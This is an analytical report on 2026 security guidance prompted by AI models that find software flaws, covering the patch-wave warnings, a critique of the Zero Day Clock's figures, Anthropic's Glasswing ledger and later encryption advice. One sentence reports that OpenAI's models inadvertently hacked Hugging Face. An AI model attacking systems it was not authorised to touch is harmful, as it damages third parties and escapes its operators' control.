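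The reviewers' employers included Google, Netflix, Wells Fargo and the National Football League. All the employers SANS named were large, and the advice suits large organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) has a register of 13 risks, ten questions for judging a security programme, a section for briefing the board, and 11 priority actions with start dates and deadlines. The lead authors acknowledged that their timetable might prove unrealistic and that readers should allow for their organisation's size and budget.

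The right-hand column below gives a reasonable version of each action for a firm of ten people with an outside IT provider. It is not part of the briefing.

| Priority action | Start | Finish within | For a ten-person firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI agents to check your own code | This week | Ongoing | Nothing, unless it writes software |
| Require security staff to use AI agents | This week | Ongoing | Nothing; it has no security staff |
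| Protect those agents | This month | 45 days | Limit what any AI assistant can read and send |
| Set up a group to approve new defences quickly | This week | 6 months | Nothing; the owner can decide |
| Prepare for continuous patching | This week | 45 days | Turn on automatic updates and ask the provider about everything else |
| Update risk models and reports | This week | 45 days | Nothing |
| List systems and remove those not needed | This month | 90 days | List devices and programs, and switch off unused ones |
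| Strengthen basic defences | This month | 6 months | Turn on a second login step everywhere |
| Set traps, such as fake files that raise an alarm | Next 90 days | 6 months | Nothing |
| Automate the response to attacks | Next 90 days | 12 months | Nothing, unless the provider offers it |
| Create a permanent team to find and fix flaws | Next 6 months | 12 months | Nothing |

A small firm could therefore usefully act on four of the 11 actions, none of which depends on Mythos Preview. Three of them (updates, an inventory and a second login step) were standard advice long before 2026. An owner would have to read the whole table to find them, because the first two actions are for companies with programmers and security staff. The list also omits backups, which a small firm needs more than most of the listed actions.

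One technical measure in the briefing, egress filtering, would help a small firm whose provider can set it up. It blocks outbound connections that a machine has no reason to make. According to the briefing, it blocked every public Log4j exploit. Those exploits made the victim's program fetch code from the attacker's computer, so a rule that stopped the letting agency's camera server from contacting unfamiliar computers would have blocked them, even though nobody knew the server contained Log4j. Egress filtering would also work against flaws that nobody has found yet.

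Another of the ten questions that is useful to a small firm is whether the organisation knows how to get urgent work done by its most important suppliers. For the architects, that means asking the IT provider how soon it installs an urgent update, and who does the work if both of its engineers are busy. This takes one phone call and matters more to the practice than most of the other actions.

The paper was written so quickly that some contradictions remained. The lead authors concluded that every action could begin that week, but their table starts three of them later than that month. They advised treating long-term goals as at most a quarter away, yet five of the 11 actions take six or twelve months. They did acknowledge the most awkward conflict, which is between patching faster and waiting a few days to install updates, as some organisations do because attackers sometimes tamper with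 them. Version 1.0, published almost three weeks after the first draft, left that choice to the reader's judgement and still labelled the risk register and the action table as drafts.

### How the NCSC's shorter advice differed

Whitehouse attributed the coming patches to technical debt, the old faults and shortcuts that suppliers leave in software because fixing them never seems urgent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reported that he expected a "forced correction". The debt exists in open-source, commercial and privately written software, and in online services, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for 'vulnerability patch wave'*.

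| | Briefing | NCSC post |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Heads of security | All organisations |
| Main problem | AI speeds up attackers more than it speeds up patching | AI exposes decades of technical debt |
| Who can use AI to attack | Average criminals, soon if not already | People with enough skill and knowledge |
| What to expect | Several large waves, perhaps in rapid succession | A surge of updates over the next few years |
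| When to start | This week for five actions | Now |
| How to handle updates | Build the capacity to sort and install them within 45 days | Install them automatically where possible and rank the rest by SSVC |

The two documents agree on patching but differ on who can use AI to attack. In The Record, Whitehouse attributed the greater risk to the use of AI "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". The briefing said that AI was removing the need for skill. If Whitehouse was right, most criminals would still depend on exploits that others had written, and a small firm that installed patches promptly would be about as safe as before. If the briefing was right, many more people could attack obscure products that no expert had bothered with, such as the agency's cameras. Neither document contains evidence that settles the question. Mythos Preview could work alone in AISI's tests,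 which supports the briefing's view, but criminals did not have public access to it in April and May.

For small organisations the NCSC's advice was better. Automatic updates take minutes to turn on, cost nothing, and protect against flaws whether people or AI find them. Someone who understands SSVC still has to rank the remaining updates, but the IT provider can do that.

The tone changed as others passed the post on. Greater Birmingham Chambers told boards that AI was "shrinking response time from months to hours", and that companies seeking Cyber Essentials might be unable to keep up with the number of updates. Kascade's *The "Vulnerability Patch Wave" is coming*, a simplified version by a British firm, told businesses that they had time to prepare, which was closer to what Whitehouse had written. However, the chamber was right to connect the warning to Cyber Essentials, because a board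 can check whether its company meets the scheme's 14-day limit. *Are You Ready For The Patch Wave?* (2026), from the government's Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, put the warning in plain language for organisations on the island.

Some organisations went beyond the advice. In the week of the NCSC's post, NHS England, which runs the country's health service, ordered staff to make nearly all its public source code private by 11 May because of AI's ability to find flaws, according to *The NCSC says brace for a patch wave* on the commentary site Steelwise. Hiding code can delay attackers by making it harder for outsiders to scan, but the flaws remain, and anyone who copied the code earlier still has it. It also stops outside researchers from finding and reporting flaws.

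The briefing spread most widely among organisations with staff to read it. An advisory board at the City of San Diego (2026) attached it to recommendations on police surveillance technology. The board recommended that "system patches should be deployed in a timely manner", general advice that did not require the 30-page briefing.

### Where the "hours" came from

Lee recommended one sentence from the briefing above all others: "The window between discovery and weaponization has collapsed into hours." The figure behind it comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp, head of security at Sysdig, introduced in March. SANS reported that the clock's average time from disclosure to confirmed attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026, but the 2.3-year figure is for 2018.

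Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, which also explains the method, shows what the number counts. The clock starts when the US National Vulnerability Database publishes a flaw, and stops at the first confirmed sign that attackers have used it. It covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, about 3,500 of the 235,000 published since 2018, or 1.5%. For each year Epp's site then leaves out the highest 5% and lowest 5% of the gaps and averages the rest. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives the results as they stood on 11 May:

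| Year of flaw | Flaws counted | Median gap, days | Average gap, days | Attacked by publication day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% |

The main problem is that recent flaws have not had time to be attacked late. Suppose that attackers eventually use 100 of the flaws published each year, always 40 on the day of publication, 10 after 60 days, and 50 after three years. Measured many years later, the average gap between publication and attack is 554 days. Measured after a few months, it is 12 days, because only the first 50 flaws have been attacked. The share attacked on the first day appears to double, from 40% to 80%, though attackers' behavior has not changed. Epp's site lists this bias among its limitations, but the briefing does not mention it.

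The early gaps may also be too long. CISA's catalogue and VulnCheck, the clock's largest source, both date from 2021. If attackers used a flaw in 2018 but nobody recorded the attack until the catalogue opened in November 2021, the clock would show a gap of about three years. For 19% of the flaws, Epp's site partly corrects for this by using the date exploit code appeared, but publishing an exploit is not the same as attacking someone with it. In a March post, *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) complained that the site gave two different definitions of its measure. He thought the chart showed "more of a data skew than anything else", although he could not prove this without the raw data. Jericho is a specialist on VulnDB, a competing commercial vulnerability database, but several of his objections match limitations that the site acknowledges.

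The clock's start date also causes errors. It is the day the national database publishes a flaw, which is often after the supplier has announced it. If a supplier announces a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Tuesday and the database publishes it on Thursday, the clock records an attack two days before disclosure. For 2024, Jericho's database lists 89 flaws that attackers used before disclosure, while the clock lists 320.

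With so few flaws from 2026, the average also moved a lot. It was 1.6 days in March, according to Jericho, and 9 hours in the version quoted by AI Era's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, a third-party summary. It was 2.4 days on 11 May. Gerlach (2026) reported in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* that it was minus 23 hours in August. Missing data can make an average negative. If attackers use one flaw 10 days before publication and another 200 days after it, the average gap is 95 days, but until the second attack happens, the average is minus 10 days. Gerlach accepted that recent figures were too low but wrongly argued that missing data "can only pull a number toward zero", so a negative average must be real.

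Other measures of the same thing produce very different results. The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured how long newly published serious flaws took to reach CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covered every flaw that attackers were first seen using between January and June, regardless of its age. Penligent, another security company, compared the two and warned against treating them as interchangeable.

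| Source | Flaws included | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | Numbered in 2026 and already attacked by May | 0 days |
| Rapid7 | High and critical, listed by CISA in 2025 | 5 days, down from 8.5 |
| VulnCheck | First seen attacked in the first half of 2026, of any age | 80 days |

VulnCheck's method avoids the missing-data problem because it starts from the attacks and looks back. About 30% of the 495 flaws it studied were more than a year old. The share that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%, although the median gap also shortened. These findings suggest that attackers are speeding up much more gradually than the clock implies. In 2021, before AI could have played much part, CISA had already found that attackers were using 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure.

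None of these figures measures how long a small firm has before an attack. If its products account for 500 flaws a year, then by the clock's count attackers would eventually use seven or eight of them, perhaps five by the day of publication. No patching schedule protects the firm from those five at first, so it depends on basic defences such as a second login step and keeping systems off the internet. Automatic updates are fast enough for nearly all of the rest.

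In an appendix to the briefing, the lead authors conceded that faster exploitation had not yet brought a proportional increase in damage, and that many of the worst recent incidents had involved stolen passwords or deception. They called the clock "a leading indicator" rather than a measure of current damage. That caveat should have appeared beside the headline, since the section for boards says that the time to a serious incident has fallen from weeks to hours. Six people who worked on the briefing, including Evron and Lee, had also signed the clock's call to action, so they were not well placed to question its figure.

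### Speed, authority and AI-written notes

Evron defended the three-day timetable in the SANS press release, saying that CISOs "needed it now, not when it was perfect". This is a good argument for the parts of the briefing that repeated settled advice, because consultation would have added little to them, but it is weaker for the newer parts. The lead authors told organisations to require AI agents for all security work, starting that week, and in the same document called those agents "insecure by default". They asked for security controls from the outset, but allowed 45 days to finish protecting the agents. A slower process would probably have told organisations to finish protecting the agents before requiring their use.

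The briefing had less authority than its list of names suggests. Former officials such as Easterly and Joyce took part as individuals, SANS noted that all authors and reviewers represented only themselves, and no agency was responsible for its accuracy. The NCSC's post took almost five times as long, but an organisation could cite it to an insurer or a customer as official advice. Publishing a draft marked as such, then an official version a few weeks later, serves readers well if the official body has time to correct the draft. In this case the two groups worked separately, and the clock's figure stayed in version 1.0.

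The Cloud Security Alliance also published notes produced with the help of AI and marked as not officially reviewed. Such notes can appear within hours, and a specialist can use them as a list of things to check. The label does little for readers who cannot check the notes themselves, and it tends to get lost when others quote the text. Summaries of the briefing show how easily errors enter. AI Era, for example, dated Glasswing's launch to 12 May, five weeks after the actual date. SANS used Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool, to turn the briefing into a podcast, a video and quizzes for people who would not read 30 pages. This was a safer use of AI than having it write the advice, because specialists had reviewed the briefing.

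### Sellers and sceptics

Security companies quickly linked their products to the advice. Automox's *What Mythos Ready Means for Your Patch and Remediation Strategy* is a customer post based on the briefing, and Check Point's *The NCSC Patch Wave Is Coming* explains how one of its products could help customers respond to the NCSC's warning. Gerlach's post about the clock ends by recommending his company's tool for checking code. Like the consultants and banks before 2000, these companies spread the warning but had little reason to tell a ten-person firm that automatic updates might be enough.

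The briefing has its own conflict of interest. Under its first action, it recommends several tools, including OpenAnt from Evron's company, Knostic. OpenAnt is open source, and the briefing lists it with tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, so Knostic probably gained little directly. But the briefing tells every reader to adopt AI agents, and Knostic used its page about the briefing to promote products that protect such agents.

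Some commentators doubted the alarm. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* left open whether Mythos would change the search for flaws or was "a load of hot air". Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, an article for Airbus's security business, argued that companies should look past the marketing to the work the model would create for them. Some evidence supported this caution. Mozilla reported that Mythos had found 271 flaws in Firefox, but only three warranted a CVE number. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) later found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws.

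Lee wrote that most of the commentary had been either "we're all going to die" or "this is just marketing", and that neither gave security chiefs practical help. He had added hype to the risk register because people who tire of exaggerated claims may miss the real changes. He also joked about how often he had cut the word "unprecedented" from the draft, but the published text still predicts that the volume of flaws "will exceed anything we have experienced before".

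His best reply is that the basic measures are worth taking whether or not the alarm was justified. This is true of automatic updates, an inventory and a second login step. But the briefing also recommends hiring more staff and building a permanent team to search for flaws, which are good investments only if the wave of patches is as large as the lead authors expected.

The briefing ends by comparing Mythos with the year 2000 problem, "a systemic threat with a hard deadline" that the industry had met through disciplined effort. Joyce called the comparison apt in Joyce Cyber's *Getting "Mythos Ready" with your Defenses*. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, a Glasswing partner, said instead that this time the deadline had already passed. The comparison leaves out the small firms that ignored the warnings before 2000 and mostly came to no harm. It also implies an end date,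 after which organisations could count the failures and stand down staff. AI-found flaws have no such date, so advice that depends on a 90-day burst of effort will need repeating. A small firm is better served by measures that keep working without attention.

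## Whether the advice fitted events, June to December 2026

The wave of patches that the NCSC predicted in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) arrived within about six months. Suppliers and researchers recorded more than 100,000 new flaws between January and mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. In October alone, Microsoft fixed more flaws than in any earlier full year. The spring warning that attackers would exploit new flaws within hours is harder to judge because the most detailed data on attacks end in June.

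### What the counts measure

The total of 100,000 comes from *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article by the French technology site Clubic (2026), which also reported VulnCheck's view that AI caused most of the increase. The total counts flaws that someone found and reported, many of which had been in software for years. A rise can therefore be good news if suppliers fix the flaws before attackers use them.

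Clubic added that the share of flaws under attack had stayed near 1.4%. VulnCheck calculates this share by dividing the number of flaws first seen under attack in a period, whatever their age, by the number published in that period. In the first half of 2026, 495 flaws were first seen under attack and, working back from the percentage, about 35,000 were published. The share had peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and fell mainly because the number of published flaws grew quickly. In the first half of 2026, 45% more flaws were published than in the previous six months, but only 10% more were first seen under attack. Attackers may take up some flaws years after publication, so the 1.4% is not the chance that a flaw published in 2026 will ever be attacked.

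If the share of flaws that attackers use stays the same while the total grows, the number of attacked flaws still rises. If 1.4% applied to all 100,000 flaws, attackers had begun using about 1,400 of them by mid-November. More than 900 of those would fall in the four and a half months after June, more than double the monthly rate of the first half. But if Clubic's figure repeats VulnCheck's result for January to June, it does not cover the autumn.

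VulnCheck found little sign in the first half of 2026 of the sudden acceleration that the April briefing had described. Attackers used roughly 200 newly published flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. One-third of newly attacked flaws were in website software, largely in WordPress add-ons. This matters to small firms, many of which paid someone to build a WordPress site and have not updated it since. Turning on automatic updates for the add-ons is quicker than most of the steps recommended in the spring documents.

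Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in its own products in October 2026 and credited language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* by Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site. Anthropic had reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security equipment, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Oracle, a business software company, moved from quarterly to monthly fixes, according to The Next Web.

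A small office like the architects' has less extra work than these numbers suggest, because one overnight update can contain hundreds of fixes. A hospital that has to test each bundle against its medical software has much more to do, and a larger bundle is more likely to break something, as the Meltdown updates did in 2018.

### Thousands of reports and few confirmed fixes

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found and that it has reported to the people who maintain the software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined it for VulnCheck when Project Glasswing was almost five months old. Anthropic said it had 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger:

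| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, with no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported to the maintainer | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

By November, VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 as reported but not confirmed as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The number not confirmed as fixed had more than doubled, while the number fixed had risen by 15.

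The ledger probably understates the number of fixes. Anthropic had updated it in bulk only twice by the time of Garrity's review, and the company's dashboard showed 421 fixes when the ledger showed 202. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. But Anthropic itself said the bottleneck was the people who have to check each finding before reporting it, and maintainers then have to check it again.

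Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Garrity saw such cases, and the fact that withdrawals outnumbered fixes, as reasons to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were genuine. The ledger is inconclusive, because withdrawn and duplicate entries made up 55% of the cases that had reached an outcome but only 9% of all entries. Rejecting a bad report is usually quicker than fixing a real fault, so the true rate of false alarms probably lies between those two figures.

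Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is stronger evidence of exaggeration. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers know how people use their software, but they also have a reason to play down its faults.

Anthropic also missed its own deadlines. VulnCheck pointed out in June that 168 findings were about to reach the 90-day limit, after which Anthropic's policy called for publishing them. By late July more than 150 had passed the limit, and Anthropic had added nothing to the ledger.

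The spring advice concentrated on installing patches faster, but the backlog includes thousands of flaws with no confirmed fix. Until a patch exists, firms depend on measures that work against unknown faults, such as egress filtering and keeping equipment off the internet.

### How long the restriction lasted

In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws. On the earlier trend, a model this good at writing exploits would have appeared around November 2026, about seven months later than it did. Epoch AI found it unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws.

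This helps separate two warnings that advisers had often combined. The first was of a wave of patches, which depends on finding flaws. Microsoft credited language models in general for its October total, so a surge of updates would probably have come without Mythos Preview, though perhaps later or smaller. The second was of attacks within hours, which depend on writing exploits, where Mythos Preview's lead was clearer.

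Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic was now limiting what ordinary customers could do with the model rather than who could use it. Suppliers outside Project Glasswing had nine weeks before a model of this class went on general sale, and a company that releases updates every quarter might not have shipped one in that time.

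### The second round of guidance

Guidance published from June onwards had different readers in mind, and much of it went beyond patching.

| Date in 2026 | Issuer | Readers | Main request | What a ten-person firm could take from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Five Eyes partners (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) | Boards and executives | Make sure that controls work in a real incident | Try restoring a backup |
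| June | Cloud Security Alliance | Users of 281 open-source projects | Treat newly disclosed flaws as emergencies | Ask the IT provider whether it tracks them |
| 18 June | New Zealand's NCSC | Network defenders | Assume that attackers will get in, and expose less to the internet | Disconnect equipment that does not need to be online |
| After May | UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial firms, particularly small and medium-sized ones | Answer questions about ownership, fixing and suppliers | Ask suppliers how they will handle more patches |
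| 27 August | More than 100 companies | Organisations, especially critical infrastructure | Strengthen defences within months | Nothing new |

NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) fits the later events best. It advises readers to list their systems, find out which are reachable from the internet, and decide which need to be, and it recommends other protective measures for those that do. These steps help with flaws that have no patch. For organisations that want to scan their own code with AI, it recommends running the tool with few permissions, preferably in a test environment, and warns that an online service may send source code to its supplier. Most of this advice assumes technical staff, but a provider could do the exposure check for a small client in an afternoon.

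The Cloud Security Alliance asked for too much. Maintainers rated only about half of the findings in Garrity's comparison as critical or high, and by July VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on one of the 126 Glasswing findings with CVE numbers. An organisation that treated every disclosure in 281 projects as an emergency would have spent most of its effort on flaws that nobody was attacking. It would have done better to check first whether the affected system was online and whether attacks had begun, as CISA's June directive tells federal agencies to do.

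The FCA, which regulates British financial firms, collected what firms had told it about testing and preparing for advanced AI models. It said the results were meant particularly for small and medium-sized firms and introduced no new rules, guidance or expectations. Firms reported that finding flaws had become easier than checking and fixing them. Some had found that a model could combine several low-rated flaws into one serious attack. They were therefore paying more attention to what an attack could disrupt and less to each flaw's score.

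The FCA turned these observations into 12 questions. Four are mainly about a firm's own use of AI to look for flaws, which few small firms do. The review's stated readers are leaders in operational resilience, technology, risk and cyber resilience, but in a five-person firm of financial advisers the owner would fill all four roles. That owner could still use two of the questions: whether the firm knows which systems and suppliers it depends on, and whether it has asked its main suppliers how they are preparing, which it could do by email the same day.

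Because the FCA added no rules, it could publish without a long consultation, and small firms did not have to prove that they had complied. But an owner with little time can safely ignore the review. The FCA also published firms' own accounts without saying how many firms had taken part, so readers can see which difficulties firms reported but not how common they were. For more detail, the FCA referred readers to guidance from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a financial industry group, and to a statement by the G7's cyber experts.

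### Whether small organisations acted

None of these counts measures what small organisations did after April. DSIT collected its latest survey answers in late 2025, before Mythos Preview. The slowdown in patching that Verizon found (summarised in Tenable, 2026) also came before the surge, and the figure does not separate small firms from large ones. VulnCheck counts the flaws that attackers use, not the firms that fixed them.

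Cyber Essentials was still growing in September, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), but the certificate counts are weak evidence that firms followed the spring advice. The counts cover the year to June 2026, and only the last three months of that year came after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Contract requirements also pushed the number up.

Many small firms installed the October patches because Windows does so by default. This protects them, but it does not show that they followed the spring advice. A fairer test would look at steps that someone has to choose, such as a 14-day limit for updates or a second login step, both of which DSIT's survey covered before the spring. If DSIT asks the same questions again, a clear rise among firms with fewer than 50 staff would be the first good sign that the advice reached them, though stricter certification rules could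 also explain part of the rise.

### Overdone, or held down by preparation

VulnCheck concluded in July that AI's ability to find and exploit flaws had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", and called the impact real but modest. Its data for the first half of the year support this view. Attackers used AI-found flaws no more often than other flaws, and quick attacks on new flaws had not increased.

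Those data end on 30 June, so they are weak evidence of what happens when attackers have such models. By then, outsiders had been able to use Fable 5 for only three weeks, with safeguards in place. VulnCheck also warned that evidence of attacks often surfaces long after a flaw is published.

The companies and agencies that issued warnings did not think the danger had passed. The Five Eyes partners said in June that the timeline was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies used similar words in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many signatories sell AI models or defences against attacks, but figures that end in June cannot refute a warning about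 the months that follow.

A serious incident also occurred in July, when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI said in late August that it could have reacted sooner. The spring documents had mostly described people using AI to attack others, but this attack came from a developer's own system. The basic defences are much the same in both cases, but an organisation cannot predict an attack like this one from what criminals are doing.

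The other explanation is that restricted access and early patches prevented harm. The best support for this is the timing, since large suppliers had two months to fix their products before the public release. But harm in those months would also have been low if the danger had been small, and the quiet start to 2000 was hard to interpret for the same reason.

Comparing suppliers could help separate the explanations. If early access prevented attacks, exploitation should have grown more slowly in products whose makers had the model than in similar products whose makers did not. Website software accounted for a larger share of attacks than usual in the first half, and small developers write many WordPress add-ons. This is consistent with early access helping the large suppliers, but it is weak evidence, because specialist security firms have recorded far more add-on flaws since 2024, and better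 recording would produce the same pattern.

On present evidence, the NCSC's advice has held up better than the most urgent parts of the April briefing. The surge of updates came, but the first-half data did not justify emergency hiring or a permanent flaw-finding team for most organisations, unless they write widely used software.

### Encryption weaknesses that nobody would describe

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's NCSC urged organisations to replace some of their encryption faster, partly because of weaknesses that nobody would describe in public.

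Public-key encryption lets two computers with no prior contact set up a shared secret over an open connection. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve. The widely used RSA method, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve such problems, though none exists yet. NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

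Two discoveries became public within days of each other, and many people confused them:

| | Work that Anthropic published on 30 November | Findings that the companies withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What it affects | Mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some encryption now in use, which nobody has named |
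| Danger today | None in practice; the attack needs an enormous quantum computer | No immediate threat, according to the companies |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes | No |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the published work made Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the two new standards over the long run. The advice to adopt them is still sound, because the withheld findings concern the old methods and, as far as anyone has said, the new standards remain secure against every existing computer.

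The companies had told the government about the withheld findings months earlier. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked them to pause the work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. He also reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Rumours spread because OpenAI and Anthropic withheld details of their cryptography research. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) described speculation that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that conflicting warnings also unsettled markets. In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said that the weaknesses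 did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and had no connection to the published work. Saying both on 2 December would not have helped an attacker and would probably have prevented some of the confusion.

#### Advice that does not depend on the secret

The NSA could still give useful advice because the remedy is the same whatever the weakness. It told operators of US national security systems to list where they use public-key encryption, update the systems that issue digital certificates, move web connections to a newer protocol, and plan for equipment they cannot update. The federal government already had a 2030 deadline for the whole change.

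Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington policy group, noted that the NSA's press release used the word "immediately" for tasks that would take months or years. In the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), he supported starting at once but said that trying to finish at once would cause outages. Some steps also depend on others; for instance, an organisation cannot issue new certificates until it has set up the authority that signs them. As of September, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers need.

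Secrecy does prevent advisers from ranking the work by where the weakness is. Suppose a manufacturer has an old remote-access device that uses RSA and a payment system that uses elliptic curves, the other common public-key method. The manufacturer should replace the device first if the weakness is in RSA, and the payment system first if it is in elliptic curves. If it doesn't know which method is weak, it can rank the systems only by how long their data must stay secret and how hard they are to replace. The NSA's inventory step is useful in either case, as an inventory was for Log4j.

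The NCSC referred organisations to its existing timetable. Its target of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work did not change, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026). Richard Horne, the agency's head, asked organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users. US-CERT's first Spectre and Meltdown alert had not made that distinction. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), published a day later, also told organisations to prepare for faster change in cryptography generally.

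For the architects, a measured approach means keeping browsers and operating systems up to date, asking their cloud provider when it will switch to the new standards, and choosing remote-access equipment that supports those standards when theirs next needs renewing. They have no reason to hire a cryptography consultant. The news reached small-business readers quickly. *Eight tech giants urge encryption upgrade after NSA warning on AI* (Young, 2026) had appeared in the British magazine Business Matters by 3 December, reporting a joint call by Google, Microsoft and six other companies, while the local chamber in Birmingham had taken 45 days to pass on the Mythos warning.

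#### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argued that people trust encryption because it has survived repeated attacks, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so if American companies stopped, others could find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses, but her argument does not depend on those products.

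VandeHei reported that intelligence officials were concerned China might steal the work. This is a better objection than the claim that research reveals what would otherwise stay hidden forever, because a stolen result saves an adversary time even if it would have found the same thing later. Whether the research does more good than harm therefore depends on how much time it saves attackers compared with defenders. After seeing the findings, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the migration of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is evidence that the research helps defenders.

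Other cryptographers disagree about how much AI could weaken encryption. Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, said in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at attacking encryption, because the world was already changing its methods. He made an exception for the case where AI undermined all the hard problems that encryption relies on at once (quoted in Willison, 2026). By October he was writing more pessimistically. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, was more optimistic because cryptographers tend to build in large safety margins. Eli Ben-Sasson, who has worked in the field for almost three decades, saw no immediate threat but urged preparation in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026).

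Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking such claims. In July Anthropic had published an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and a new way to attack a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Cryptography Engineering (2026) explained that anyone could verify a full attack such as the one on HAWK by running the code, which took a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK. A small speed-up is harder to verify, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. Outsiders have only the word of the companies and the government for the December findings, and the companies also want to avoid limits on their research.

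An ordinary embargo ends when the supplier has a patch. In this case every organisation has to replace its own encryption, which will take until at least 2030 under the federal timetable. Keeping the details secret until then would work only if no other laboratory found them for about four years. In their statement, the companies gave no date for publishing the details.
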